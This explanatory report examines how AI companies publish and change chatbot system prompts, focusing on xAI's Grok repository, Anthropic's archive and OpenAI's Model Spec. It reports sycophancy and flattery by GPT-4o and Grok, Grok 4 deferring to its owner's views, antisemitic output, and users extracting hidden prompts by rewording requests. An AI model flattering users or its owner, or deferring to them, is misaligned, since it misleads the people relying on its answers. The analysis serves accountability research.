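In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read writes that a badly worded prompt and new training data probably caused the posts together. He adds a theory from Walls that xAI had put Grok 4 on X before announcing it. The evidence for this is slight: the bot answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein during the episode in the first person, as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 was later found to look up Musk's views. Read speculates from this that Grok was imitating Musk, whom he accuses of antisemitism, without Musk's sense of where to stop.

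If the X bot was running a different model from the private Grok, that would explain why the private Grok behaved normally, so the model's weights can't be entirely ruled out as a cause. But a different model would not explain why the trouble coincided with the code update, so the old instructions remain the best-supported trigger. xAI has published nothing that shows how much the training contributed.

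A later study suggests that Grok's readiness to mirror people extends beyond one faulty prompt. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several assistants in conversations where the user revealed a political identity while discussing abortion, then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on guns mirrored that identity. This is the same kind of weakness, and it appeared in private conversations with no hostile thread to copy. However, the test used a newer Grok model, so it doesn't establish what the bot of July 2025 would have done without the old lines.

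### Testing what a few words can do

Testing whether the three blamed lines caused the posts would require giving the same version of Grok the same hostile threads with each line present or absent, collecting many replies for every combination, and having people grade them without knowing which prompt produced which. xAI apparently did something like this, since it says it simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies. It identified the lines it blamed but did not publish the results. No outside test of these exact lines seems to exist, and a faithful one is probably no longer possible. According to Czopek, the bot ran on Grok 3 until July 9, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports that outsiders can no longer query that model.

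The New York Times ran a related experiment, testing how xAI's successive prompts had affected Grok's politics. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, each time with one of the prompts xAI had used at different dates.

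With the prompt of May 16, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". With the prompt of July 6, it associated the left with more violent incidents. A prompt written to move Grok in one direction moved it in both. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times article excerpted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

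One shift in Grok's answers comes close to a test of the published prompt's line about "politically incorrect" claims. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers clearly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. Neumann and colleagues' excerpt shows that the commit of July 9 deleted that line. On July 8 Grok still called the number of genders "potentially infinite", and by July 11, with another new prompt, it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff". The excerpt may not show the whole commit, though, so other deletions could have contributed to the shift.

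The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the prompts were the main source of the political slant, at least on survey questions. The tests provide little evidence about what caused the praise of Hitler, because the reporters used the prompts xAI had published, which lacked the eleven old instructions, and asked their questions outside any thread on X.

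Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked whether an outsider could detect a politically or religiously motivated prompt edit from a chatbot's answers alone. They used a method from earlier work on stolen prompts. They asked a model a handful of open questions many times under each of two system prompts, and a second program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They averaged the numbers for each batch of answers and measured how similar the two averages were. Then they repeatedly shuffled the answers between the batches to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles did, they concluded that the prompts differed.

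Some of the edits were very small. In one pair, the neutral prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", and the altered prompt added a single sentence making the assistant a Christian who believes in the Bible. In another set, the altered prompt made the model a believer in a conspiracy theory but told it not to mention this, and the questions were about politics in general. The results were these:

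| Type of edit | Models | Changed prompts detected | Unchanged prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Conspiracy theory | The same three | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Changes to Grok 4's real prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

So an added sentence can measurably change answers to questions that don't mention its subject, and the method also works with a long prompt from a real product. But the test shows only that the answers have changed, not whether they have become more hateful or in which political direction they have moved. It also assumes that the model stays the same, so on a live service an alarm could just as well come from new weights or a different search index. Frequent checks also add false alarms. With a 5% threshold, someone who tests an unchanged chatbot every day should expect one about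 every three weeks.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner

Grok 4 soon had another fault, with no known instruction behind it. Users found that it searched X for Musk's posts before answering some contested questions. Willison reproduced this by asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. The displayed reasoning included a search limited to posts from Musk's account, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Questions about abortion and immigration could also trigger these searches, but a question about the best type of mango did not. In AFP's tests, Grok referred to Musk for certain questions but not in most cases.

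The published prompt told Grok 4 to look for sources from all sides on controversial subjects and didn't mention Musk's opinions. Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so used his opinions as a guide to its own. Grok's responses to different wordings support this. When users asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", it gave a longer answer that compared the arguments. A hidden instruction remains possible, but nobody has found one.

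xAI later gave much the same explanation. In a statement of July 15 that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The commit of that day added a line that answers must "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, Musk or xAI. Two days earlier, a developer's note in the prompt had promised a repair to the model itself. The remedy that xAI announced on July 15 was a new sentence in the prompt.

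The same round of edits also covered jokes and political incorrectness. On July 12 xAI had added the sentence "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated." On July 15 it deleted lines that gave Grok "a fantastic sense of dry humor" and permission to be vulgar, as Neumann and colleagues show. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a stricter version of the political incorrectness line from the prompts after the apology, which required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". That version may come from a different file, because xAI kept separate prompts for the X bot and the Grok 4 assistant.

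News reports disagree on whether Grok's prompt still permitted politically incorrect answers after July 15. Business Ghana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI seemed to have removed the permission, while MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* says it was in the published text. The two articles probably describe parts of the same edit, in which xAI seems to have replaced the July 12 wording with that of July 6, including the line that many people had blamed for the antisemitic posts. A passage that Business Ghana quotes as new, about analysing current events with sources from all parties, matches the July 6 prompt word for word. The Decoder's summary of the Times analysis likewise says that xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

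When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the viral reports about the July 8 posts, and answered "MechaHitler". xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. It later added "even when asked" to that instruction.

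## Has publishing the prompts shown the public what changed in Grok?

When xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, it also promised a changelog, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. For the next six months, readers could see the exact wording of many edits, but they never saw the text that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts of July. By September 2026, the newest files were ten months old.

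The repository's record looks like this when set against changes to Grok that are known from other sources:

| Change to Grok | What the repository showed |
|---|---|
| February 2025: order to ignore sources on Musk and Trump | Nothing, because xAI had not set it up yet |
| May 14: edit about South Africa | Nothing; the first files went up a day later without it |
| July 6, 9, 12 and 15: edits on political incorrectness, humour and Musk's opinions | The words added and deleted, with dates |
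| July 7: eleven old instructions added to the X bot's prompt | Nothing |
| November 1 to 14: gradual switch to a new model, Grok 4.1 | Nothing |
| Mid-November: new rules on one-liners and on Musk's beliefs | The new wording |
| Models after Grok 4.1 | No new files by September 2026 |

### What xAI put in the repository

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. The Winter 2025 edition lists prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the reply bot on X, and Grok Explain, which explains posts there. The repository also held the prefixes that xAI adds to requests programmers send to Grok through the API.

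Most of the files are templates in a format called Jinja. The Chinese tutorial *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习* reprints one for Grok 3. It includes a sentence about searching the web unless the disable_search setting is on. If enable_memory is on, the prompt explains how users can delete what Grok remembers about them, and another setting determines whether the prompt uses "tap" for phones or "click" for computers. However, the repository doesn't include the software that fills in the templates, so outsiders can't tell which settings were on for a particular user or whether the software added anything else.

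xAI released the files under the GNU Affero General Public License. Anyone may copy and adapt them, but people who distribute an adapted version or run it as an online service must share their changes on the same terms. The licence doesn't oblige xAI to publish its own later edits.

Some of Grok's more extreme instructions became public another way. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the prompts for characters including a therapist and Ani, a romantic anime girl. One persona had explicit instructions to convince users that conspiracy theories are true, including one about "a secret global cabal". None of these characters is on the institute's list of what the repository contained.

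### What readers could do with the commits

A commit shows which words were deleted and added. When xAI announced repairs to Grok 4 on July 15, Willison could link to the new wording the same day. In February, users extracted the wording from the chatbot and needed an xAI engineer to confirm it.

Because xAI had published the prompts with dates, The New York Times could also test the political effect of successive versions. Its comparison assumes that Grok was using each prompt around the date of its commit. A commit is good evidence of what xAI published and when, but much weaker evidence of which prompt Grok was using.

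Commits also don't show whether an edit worked. Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic tests of how their system prompts affect a model. On July 15 xAI did explain the faults it wanted to fix, but gave no figures on how often they occurred before and after the change.

### The July instructions that were never public

On July 12, xAI blamed the antisemitic posts partly on an old instruction to speak bluntly and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this text was not in the history of the published prompts.

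This may have an innocent explanation. xAI described the instructions as retired, and if it retired them before May 15, they didn't belong in the first public files. But at least one of the eleven, the line about being "extremely skeptical", was in the prompt that xAI published in May. xAI may have kept that line after retiring the others, or it may still have been using more of the set than it published. The company could settle the question by releasing the old version with the dates on which Grok used it.

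Even if the omission was innocent, the repository did not fully show what the X bot was running on July 8. Anyone who checked it that day found the new line about "politically incorrect" claims, and many observers blamed that line. If xAI's later explanation is right, they blamed the wrong text because the public record was incomplete.

Willison attributed the gap to xAI updating the repository by hand, which he called "clearly not adequate for the job". He suggested that the repository should update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. An employee who copies prompts by hand may forget an edit, upload it late or miss one of several files, leaving the version on GitHub different from the one in use.

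Automatic publication would prevent these lapses. It would probably have revealed the May 14 edit as soon as it went live, unless the person responsible had also turned off the publishing tool. In July, a tool that copied only the template would have missed the eleven instructions, as the manual process did, because the code update added them separately.

For the public to catch such an addition, xAI would have to publish the final text that reaches the model. It could take this text from a test conversation to keep users' messages and saved preferences private. The additions would then have been visible on the night of July 7, before the posts praising Hitler, though someone would still have had to notice and report them.

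Readers had doubted from the start that the files were complete. In May, one commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News wrote, in a discussion reproduced by frontpage, that nothing "actually proves these are the (only) prompts being used". The commenter had no evidence of a mismatch, but eight weeks later xAI's own statement provided some.

### Grok 4 Heavy and the limits of asking the chatbot

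The same post by Willison covers Grok 4 Heavy, a version that reasons for longer and was available only on a $300-a-month plan. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had passed on a report from an anonymous subscriber who asked Heavy for its system prompt. After 98 seconds, Heavy replied that it was unable to show it. The subscriber then asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Heavy replied "Yes".

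This seemed to break with xAI's earlier policy. In February, Babuschkin had written that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected because users "should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". He had since deleted that post.

In a later correction, Willison said the refusal might have been a display fault, because Grok's prompt apparently contains XML tags (labels in angle brackets) that the app failed to display properly. Another user asked Heavy to replace the brackets with underscores and got what looked like a system prompt. In a second correction, Willison noted that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and presented that instead. He concluded that it was impossible to tell, because xAI disclosed too little about how Heavy produces its answers.

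The accusation that xAI was hiding Heavy's prompt is therefore unproven. Heavy's "Yes" is weak evidence for it, because Grok's explanations of itself had been unreliable in May. If xAI had published a file labelled as Heavy's prompt, readers could have compared it with the extracted text.

### Did the praise of Musk leave a trace?

In November 2025 the X bot began to praise Musk excessively. It ranked him above LeBron James for fitness and Jerry Seinfeld for humour, and said he would be better at resurrection than Jesus. The Verge reported in *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* that xAI had updated the prompt repository three days earlier. The additions banned "snarky one-liners" and told Grok not to base its answers on beliefs stated by Musk or xAI or in earlier Grok posts, but nothing in the files clearly explained the praise.

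If anything, the new text should have made Grok less deferential to Musk, although a rule against adopting his beliefs doesn't forbid flattering him. The July prompt for Grok 4 had included a very similar rule, with a note that the model itself would be fixed. The rule's return in November suggests that the fix was incomplete or hadn't reached the X bot.

Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me". The Daily Beast objected that many of the questions were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise him without being led to. Leading questions may explain some of the replies, but they don't explain why the private chatbot behaved differently. When The Verge asked the private chatbot to compare Musk and James, it said James had a significantly better physique.

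A new model is another possible cause. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 17, 2025) describes a model with "more natural, fluid dialogue". According to TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users*, xAI sent a growing share of real traffic to early versions from November 1 to 14, in what the article calls a silent rollout. People preferred the new model's answers in about 65% of blind comparisons, so the difference was noticeable. During those two weeks, a user could get a different model while the published prompts stayed the same.

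The timing fits, but the model card lists Grok 4.1 as available in the web and mobile apps and doesn't mention the X bot. If the private chatbot was already running Grok 4.1, its sober answer about James is evidence against the new model being the cause. The repository helped a little, because it made it very unlikely that a published prompt ordered Grok to praise Musk. After July, though, nobody could rule out such an order in text that xAI had not published.

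### No updates after November 18, 2025

SpaceXAI last updated its published prompts on November 18, 2025, according to a September 2026 copy of its GitHub page. The company kept updating other repositories in 2026, including several for programmers in the spring and summer and the one for the algorithm behind X's "For You" feed on September 10. Readers had left 66 open issues (reports or questions) and 27 proposed edits in the prompt repository, where xAI had once invited the public to comment on every change.

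The company has released Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 since the last update. It is very unlikely to have reused the old prompts for these models, because the prompts describe the company's own products. The 2025 Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett reproduce includes the sentence "xAI does not have any other products." That was certainly out of date by August 2026, when the company launched an agent app called Grok Bot. A chatbot still using the old text would have misinformed customers about what they could buy.

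Volunteers have collected leaked prompts that are newer than those in the company's own repository, but the company has not vouched for them. *System Prompts Leaks* lists a set for Grok 4.2, and by the autumn of 2026 the collection also covered Grok Bot, according to Trendshift's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks*. About 70,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the collection, compared with about 4,400 for the company's repository.

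In January 2026, when X users were getting Grok to undress women and children in photos, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* examined Grok's safety rules on GitHub, which were then two months old. The rules prohibited helping with requests clearly meant to create sexual material involving children, but they also told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily imply that someone was underage.

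X's safety team had said that users who made illegal content would face consequences. In *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, Salvaggio (2026) used the published rule to argue that the company shared the responsibility, because its employees had chosen the wording. He also suggested that the rule might draw the model's attention to the words it was meant to play down. He didn't test this, and the files alone can't show how much the rule contributed to the images. But without publication, critics would have had only the images or a leak that the company could dispute.

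Salvaggio also describes controls that a prompt file doesn't show. Software can rewrite a user's request before it reaches the image generator, and an image recognition system can label or block the result. Any changes xAI made to these controls in response to the scandal would not have appeared in the repository. The files in the repository did not change, so they contain no new safety wording either.

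xAI does not appear to have explained why the updates stopped. The halt may fit DiResta's suspicion of "transparency theater", but neglect could also explain it. The last update came before the praise of Musk drew attention and before the January scandal, so the date alone doesn't show that xAI stopped out of embarrassment. DiResta and Robertson (2026) later found a similar halt at Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, where apparently no article had been updated since April 24 and nobody had announced a stop.

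An up-to-date set of prompt files would also reveal less than one did in 2025. On October 7, 2026, Musk said that Grok Bot would use whichever model best suited a task, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Constantin (2026) notes in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that he didn't say which tasks would go to which model.

### How the AI Safety Index described the repository

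In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that xAI had published its prompts and promised regular updates. In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute wrote that the company "regularly releases the full text of the system prompt" used across its Grok products. xAI had updated the files in November, so "regularly" was reasonable, but "full text" was doubtful because xAI had admitted in July that the X bot had received instructions that were not in the public copy.

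The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, repeats the sentence about regular releases. A few lines later, it dates the last update to December 2025, while GitHub dates it to November 18. The institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, so even by the later date the files had gone unchanged for at least five months. The institute assessed Grok 4.1 but lists published prompts only for Grok 4 and Grok 3.

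The index sets a higher standard for full transparency, which requires the exact prompts in use, a version history and an explanation of the main design decisions. xAI's version history had stopped, and its explanations had mostly come after public failures. The index's entry on xAI's prompts doesn't mention the missing July text.

Despite the flattering description, xAI fell from fourth to seventh place, with an F overall and a D for information sharing, which covers ten indicators. On prompts alone, it compared well with most of its rivals. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported in May 2025 that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies to make theirs public. Some commentators on Hacker News hoped that xAI's example would pressure OpenAI and others to do the same, but the 2026 index still reports no published prompts for the deployed models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind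 or Meta.

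## Are the rules of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini more stable?

xAI's rivals also revise their chatbots' rules, and they differ mainly in how much of this a reader can follow. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its Claude apps. OpenAI publishes dated editions of its Model Spec but not ChatGPT's prompt. Google and Meta publish no prompts for their main chatbots. In the four senses of "fixed", the companies compare like this:

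| | Anthropic (Claude apps) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text stay the same? | No: three prompts for Claude Opus 5 in under four months | No: at least five revisions of the Model Spec since September 2025, and an unknown number of prompt edits | Unknown for prompts |
| Does it change by a known procedure? | Anthropic has committed to logging prompt changes, but how it approves them is unclear | Yes for the Model Spec, unknown for the prompt | Unknown for prompts |
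| Is the published text the one in use? | Only in some chats with web search off | No published prompt | No published prompt |
| Does behaviour follow the text? | It did in one informal test | Not in April 2025, when GPT-4o flattered users against the Model Spec | No published prompt to compare |

### Three prompts for one model

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has published its app prompts since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes to them online. Each model now has its own page. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of one of these pages, contains prompts dated July 24, October 30 and November 9, 2026, all under the same model name.

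Some edits were significant. The October prompt has a new section on children's medicines. Claude must take the dose from the product's label, and if it can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory. The November prompt has detailed rules on elections that the July prompt lacked. For example, Claude can help someone decide how to vote but does not fill out a ballot. Other edits, such as changing "judgement" to "judgment", only tidied the text.

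The November prompt also changes the description of a stronger model, Claude Fable. In the October prompt, Fable's additional safety measures covered biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D", meaning research on language models. The November text, which introduces version 5.2 of Fable, mentions only biology and cybersecurity. Readers can see that the wording changed between those dates, but Anthropic gives no reason on the page, so they can't tell whether the company dropped a safeguard or corrected a description.

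If a user saved an odd answer that Opus 5 gave on September 1 with web search off, the July 24 prompt would be the natural text to check it against. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can do the same for an answer from ChatGPT or Gemini without relying on a leak.

Old prompts also show slower changes. Neumann and colleagues compared Claude's published rules on creative writing and found that they had reversed within months. An earlier prompt allowed sexual or violent themes within limits, but a later one prohibited graphic sexual or violent content.

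Still, the archive is on Anthropic's own website, where the company can rewrite it, so outside copies help. In November 2025, Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had added a passage about rude users to the Haiku 4.5 prompt on November 19. In September 2026, he wrote that the Haiku 4.5 page contained the original prompt of October 15, 2025 and an update of January 18, 2026, but he didn't mention a November version. He may have skipped it for brevity, or Anthropic may have removed it.

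Willison's GitHub repository now checks Anthropic's pages once a day, so it should catch any later deletion. The repository is weaker evidence for older prompts, because he backdated those commits using Anthropic's dates.

The same September post describes the informal test in the table. Fable 5.1's prompt contained an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude should recognise the video game character Sonic, decline to draw him and offer a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison entered the parent's request, and Claude replied almost word for word as in the example. This is a very easy test, since the prompt contained the right answer.

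### What the Claude pages leave out

Anthropic now discloses that its apps also use unpublished prompts. An earlier version of its notice didn't mention them, so readers could easily have assumed that the published prompt applied to every chat in the apps.

Because of this gap, a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate archive. The published prompt for Fable 5 instructed Claude to warn an abusive user once, after which it could end the conversation with a special tool. The prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool, so an automatic summary in Willison's repository described the procedure as replaced. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, it gave detailed rules for using it and said they came from a separate block of text that follows the core prompt.

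Chatbots are unreliable sources on their own history, as Grok showed in May 2025, but they can often report instructions in their input. Anthropic had probably moved the rule to an unpublished block and changed it somewhat. Someone who compared only the two published prompts would have thought the company had removed it.

According to the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic may also send Claude reminders during a conversation when a classifier (a filter that sorts messages) is triggered or another condition is met. The prompt names six reminders, including a "cyber_warning" and an "ethics_reminder", but doesn't include their wording.

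Readers also need to know which model answered. Anthropic redirects some questions for Fable, such as those on cybersecurity, to Opus 5. When it launched Fable 5, the company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A user who selected Fable may therefore get an answer written under the Opus 5 prompt, which is on a different page.

None of these pages covers the API, where businesses write their own system prompts. This matters when Anthropic uses the app prompt to fix a safety problem. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that the models had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the Claude app's prompt. A business that builds its own chatbot on Fable 5 has to write a similar instruction itself. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list changes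 to the API, but changes to the apps and Claude Code are in separate logs.

### How much text changes

Patsakis and colleagues used Anthropic's archive to measure how quickly a prompt changes. They took 407 prompts from four volunteer-run collections on GitHub. Of these, 31 were official Anthropic prompts dated between July 2024 and May 2026, which one of the collections had archived. The other 376 were leaked or reconstructed. A program compared each prompt with the next one in the same line of models and counted the words added and removed, so a replaced word counted twice.

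The official Claude Sonnet prompts included 12 dated releases. On average, Anthropic added about 840 words and removed about 480 between releases, for a total of 1,319 words changed and a net increase of 362. This is a lot for a text of around 3,000 words. The Opus prompts changed slightly more, by 1,424 words per release.

These averages mix new models with new prompts for existing models, so they don't show how much the rules change for someone who keeps using one model. They also count every edit alike, even though a single added "not" can reverse a rule and a longer list of products adds many words without changing how Claude treats anyone.

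In a series of leaked Claude prompts from roughly the same period, 15,049 words changed from each prompt to the next, more than ten times as many as in the official series. Leaked texts include tool instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish, and those may in fact change a lot. But a volunteer may also have captured the tool instructions one time and missed them the next, which would look like a huge edit. Patsakis and colleagues warn against treating such a series as a history of what the company ran.

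Comparisons between companies also require caution, because the numbers depend on what people managed to extract and how often. In these collections, ChatGPT's prompts changed by 9,632 words per step and Grok's by only 1,940, but this doesn't show that Grok has the most stable rules.

The five pairs of official and leaked Claude prompts differed in content as well as length. Safety policy made up 34.5% of the official text and 8.9% of the leaked text, so someone who reads only the official prompts will think safety takes up a larger share of Claude's instructions than it probably does.

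However, the leaked prompts are much longer, so 8.9% of them is still more words. At average lengths of 3,080 words for the official prompts and 20,215 for the leaked ones, these shares come to about 1,060 and 1,800 words of safety policy, respectively. Some of Claude's safety rules may therefore be in the part that Anthropic doesn't publish. This is a rough estimate, because the program that sorted the text was right on only four of the six safety passages in a small check, which was itself automated.

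The study has other limits. The leaks are unverified, and for 341 of the 407 files the researchers had no near-duplicate from another collection to compare them with. They could match official and leaked prompts only for Anthropic, because the collections contained no similar official archive from any other company. The gap could be much larger or smaller at OpenAI or Google. The researchers also examined only the text of the prompts and did not test how it affected a model's answers.

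### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented prompt edit was an emergency measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company finished releasing in ChatGPT on Friday, April 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please people at the expense of honesty. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

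By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began rolling back the update, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the updated model with its original prompt, the updated model with an edited prompt, and the earlier model.

OpenAI traced the problem to training. It trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

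OpenAI's tests before the release missed this. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin had given a somewhat different explanation, writing that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*). Willison asked whether anyone had saved the prompts from before and after the fix, and Pliny the Liberator, a well-known prompt extractor, had both. The earlier prompt told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's "tone and preference", which resembles the instruction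 to match a post's tone that xAI later blamed for Grok's behaviour in July.

In its longer account, OpenAI mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix. The prompt and the training may both have contributed, but the public can't tell how much each mattered. If OpenAI had published ChatGPT's prompts with dates, readers could at least have seen whether the line about tone was new that week or had been there for months without causing trouble.

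OpenAI's stable behaviour specification, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy but did not prevent any of this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec had "an entire section" on sycophancy and that he was concerned OpenAI had released a model with goals so different from the Spec's.

OpenAI said it would add a test for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the usual measurements looked good. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early. The company admitted that it had not actively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little information. It said it would in future announce changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and explain their known limitations.

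### Announcements without the text

OpenAI has kept this promise unevenly. On June 6, 2025, about five weeks later, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was withdrawing an o4-mini snapshot it had deployed less than a week earlier. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The notes have no separate entry for the original deployment, so anyone relying on them would have learned about the snapshot only when OpenAI removed it. In January 2026, OpenAI took 25 days to list a change to thinking time.

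Many other entries appear promptly and describe specific effects. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". But OpenAI didn't specify in the entry whether it had retrained the model or added a line to the system prompt. Readers can sometimes guess which kind of change was made. Updates in February and May 2026 applied to both ChatGPT and the API, which suggests that OpenAI changed the model, since API users write their own prompts.

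OpenAI's January 22, 2026 entry on GPT-5.2 Instant's more conversational personality is unusually clear about which component changed, because its title calls the change a system prompt update. OpenAI announced the change, with its date and the model affected, but did not publish the old or new wording, so outsiders could not check whether the edit did anything else.

In the October 27 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to "further transparency" when it significantly adapts ChatGPT's behaviour, for instance through system messages. This commitment is one of the red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged a year later. It doesn't specify which adaptations are significant or whether a short description is transparent enough, so the January notice could satisfy it even though readers never saw the text.

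When OpenAI launched a study mode for students in July 2025, it said the feature ran on "custom system instructions" written with teachers and scientists. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, obtained what is probably the prompt by asking ChatGPT for it in several ways and getting the same text each time. He also noted that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to try to keep its prompts from being revealed. A patient user can therefore often find out roughly what ChatGPT's current instructions are. But users can't get last month's prompt from today's ChatGPT, so a history depends on someone having extracted and saved it at the time.

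### Google and Meta

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded "No transparency on system prompts for frontier systems" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. By June 2026 the institute had found no improvement at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

For Gemini, outsiders have only leaked prompts and no official text to check them against. Google might edit the prompt every day or leave it alone for months, and outsiders could tell only from leaks or changes in Gemini's answers. Gemini has had no scandal like Grok's, but this is weak evidence that its rules are stable, because nobody has a reason to look for an edit that causes no visible trouble.

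xAI has not updated its repository since November 2025, so Anthropic appears to be the only one of these companies that still maintains a public history of its chatbot's prompts.

### Dated specifications

OpenAI documents changes to its Model Spec far better than changes to ChatGPT's prompt. In early 2025, it put the Spec's source text in a GitHub repository, where it planned to publish new versions regularly, and dedicated the text to the public domain. It also said it would no longer write a blog post about every update. Each edition has a date, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* links to a separate page for the edition of October 29, 2026. A reader can therefore tell which edition was current on a given day.

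Finding out what changed takes more work. OpenAI's announcement of the October rewrite has a section on new and retired parts, but Mowshowitz had a separate document made to compare the full texts. He found that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages, often piecemeal. In a rewrite like this, a reader can easily miss one material change, such as the lower rank of the rule on side effects, among hundreds of harmless ones.

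Readers also can't tell from an edition's date which models follow it. OpenAI's release notes since May 2025 announce many models without naming the edition used to train them. The company's compliance tests measure older models against newer policies, which OpenAI says has a small effect on their scores. If a model breaks a rule, an outsider may not be able to tell whether its training failed or the rule was written after the model was trained.

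ChatGPT can change even when the Spec stays the same. OpenAI says that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product, which also includes features such as memory and monitoring. Its release notes list no revision of the Spec between December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. During those eight months, OpenAI edited the prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, cut thinking time, changed the style of its fast models several times and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

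The text can also change when the behaviour doesn't. The August edition removed guidance for pre-reasoning models that no longer mattered to newer ones. OpenAI had explained in March that it once advised models to show their work on difficult calculations, but that current models learn to do this in training.

Changes to Anthropic's constitution are harder to track. The company replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer document, which it expects to revise. It is unclear whether Anthropic keeps a dated copy of every edition with a list of changes. Like the Model Spec, the constitution takes effect mainly through training, so a reader would also need to know which edition Anthropic used to train each model. The prompt pages don't provide this information. The prompt that Anthropic published for Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, for example, doesn't mention the constitution.

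## Should every change to the rules be made public?

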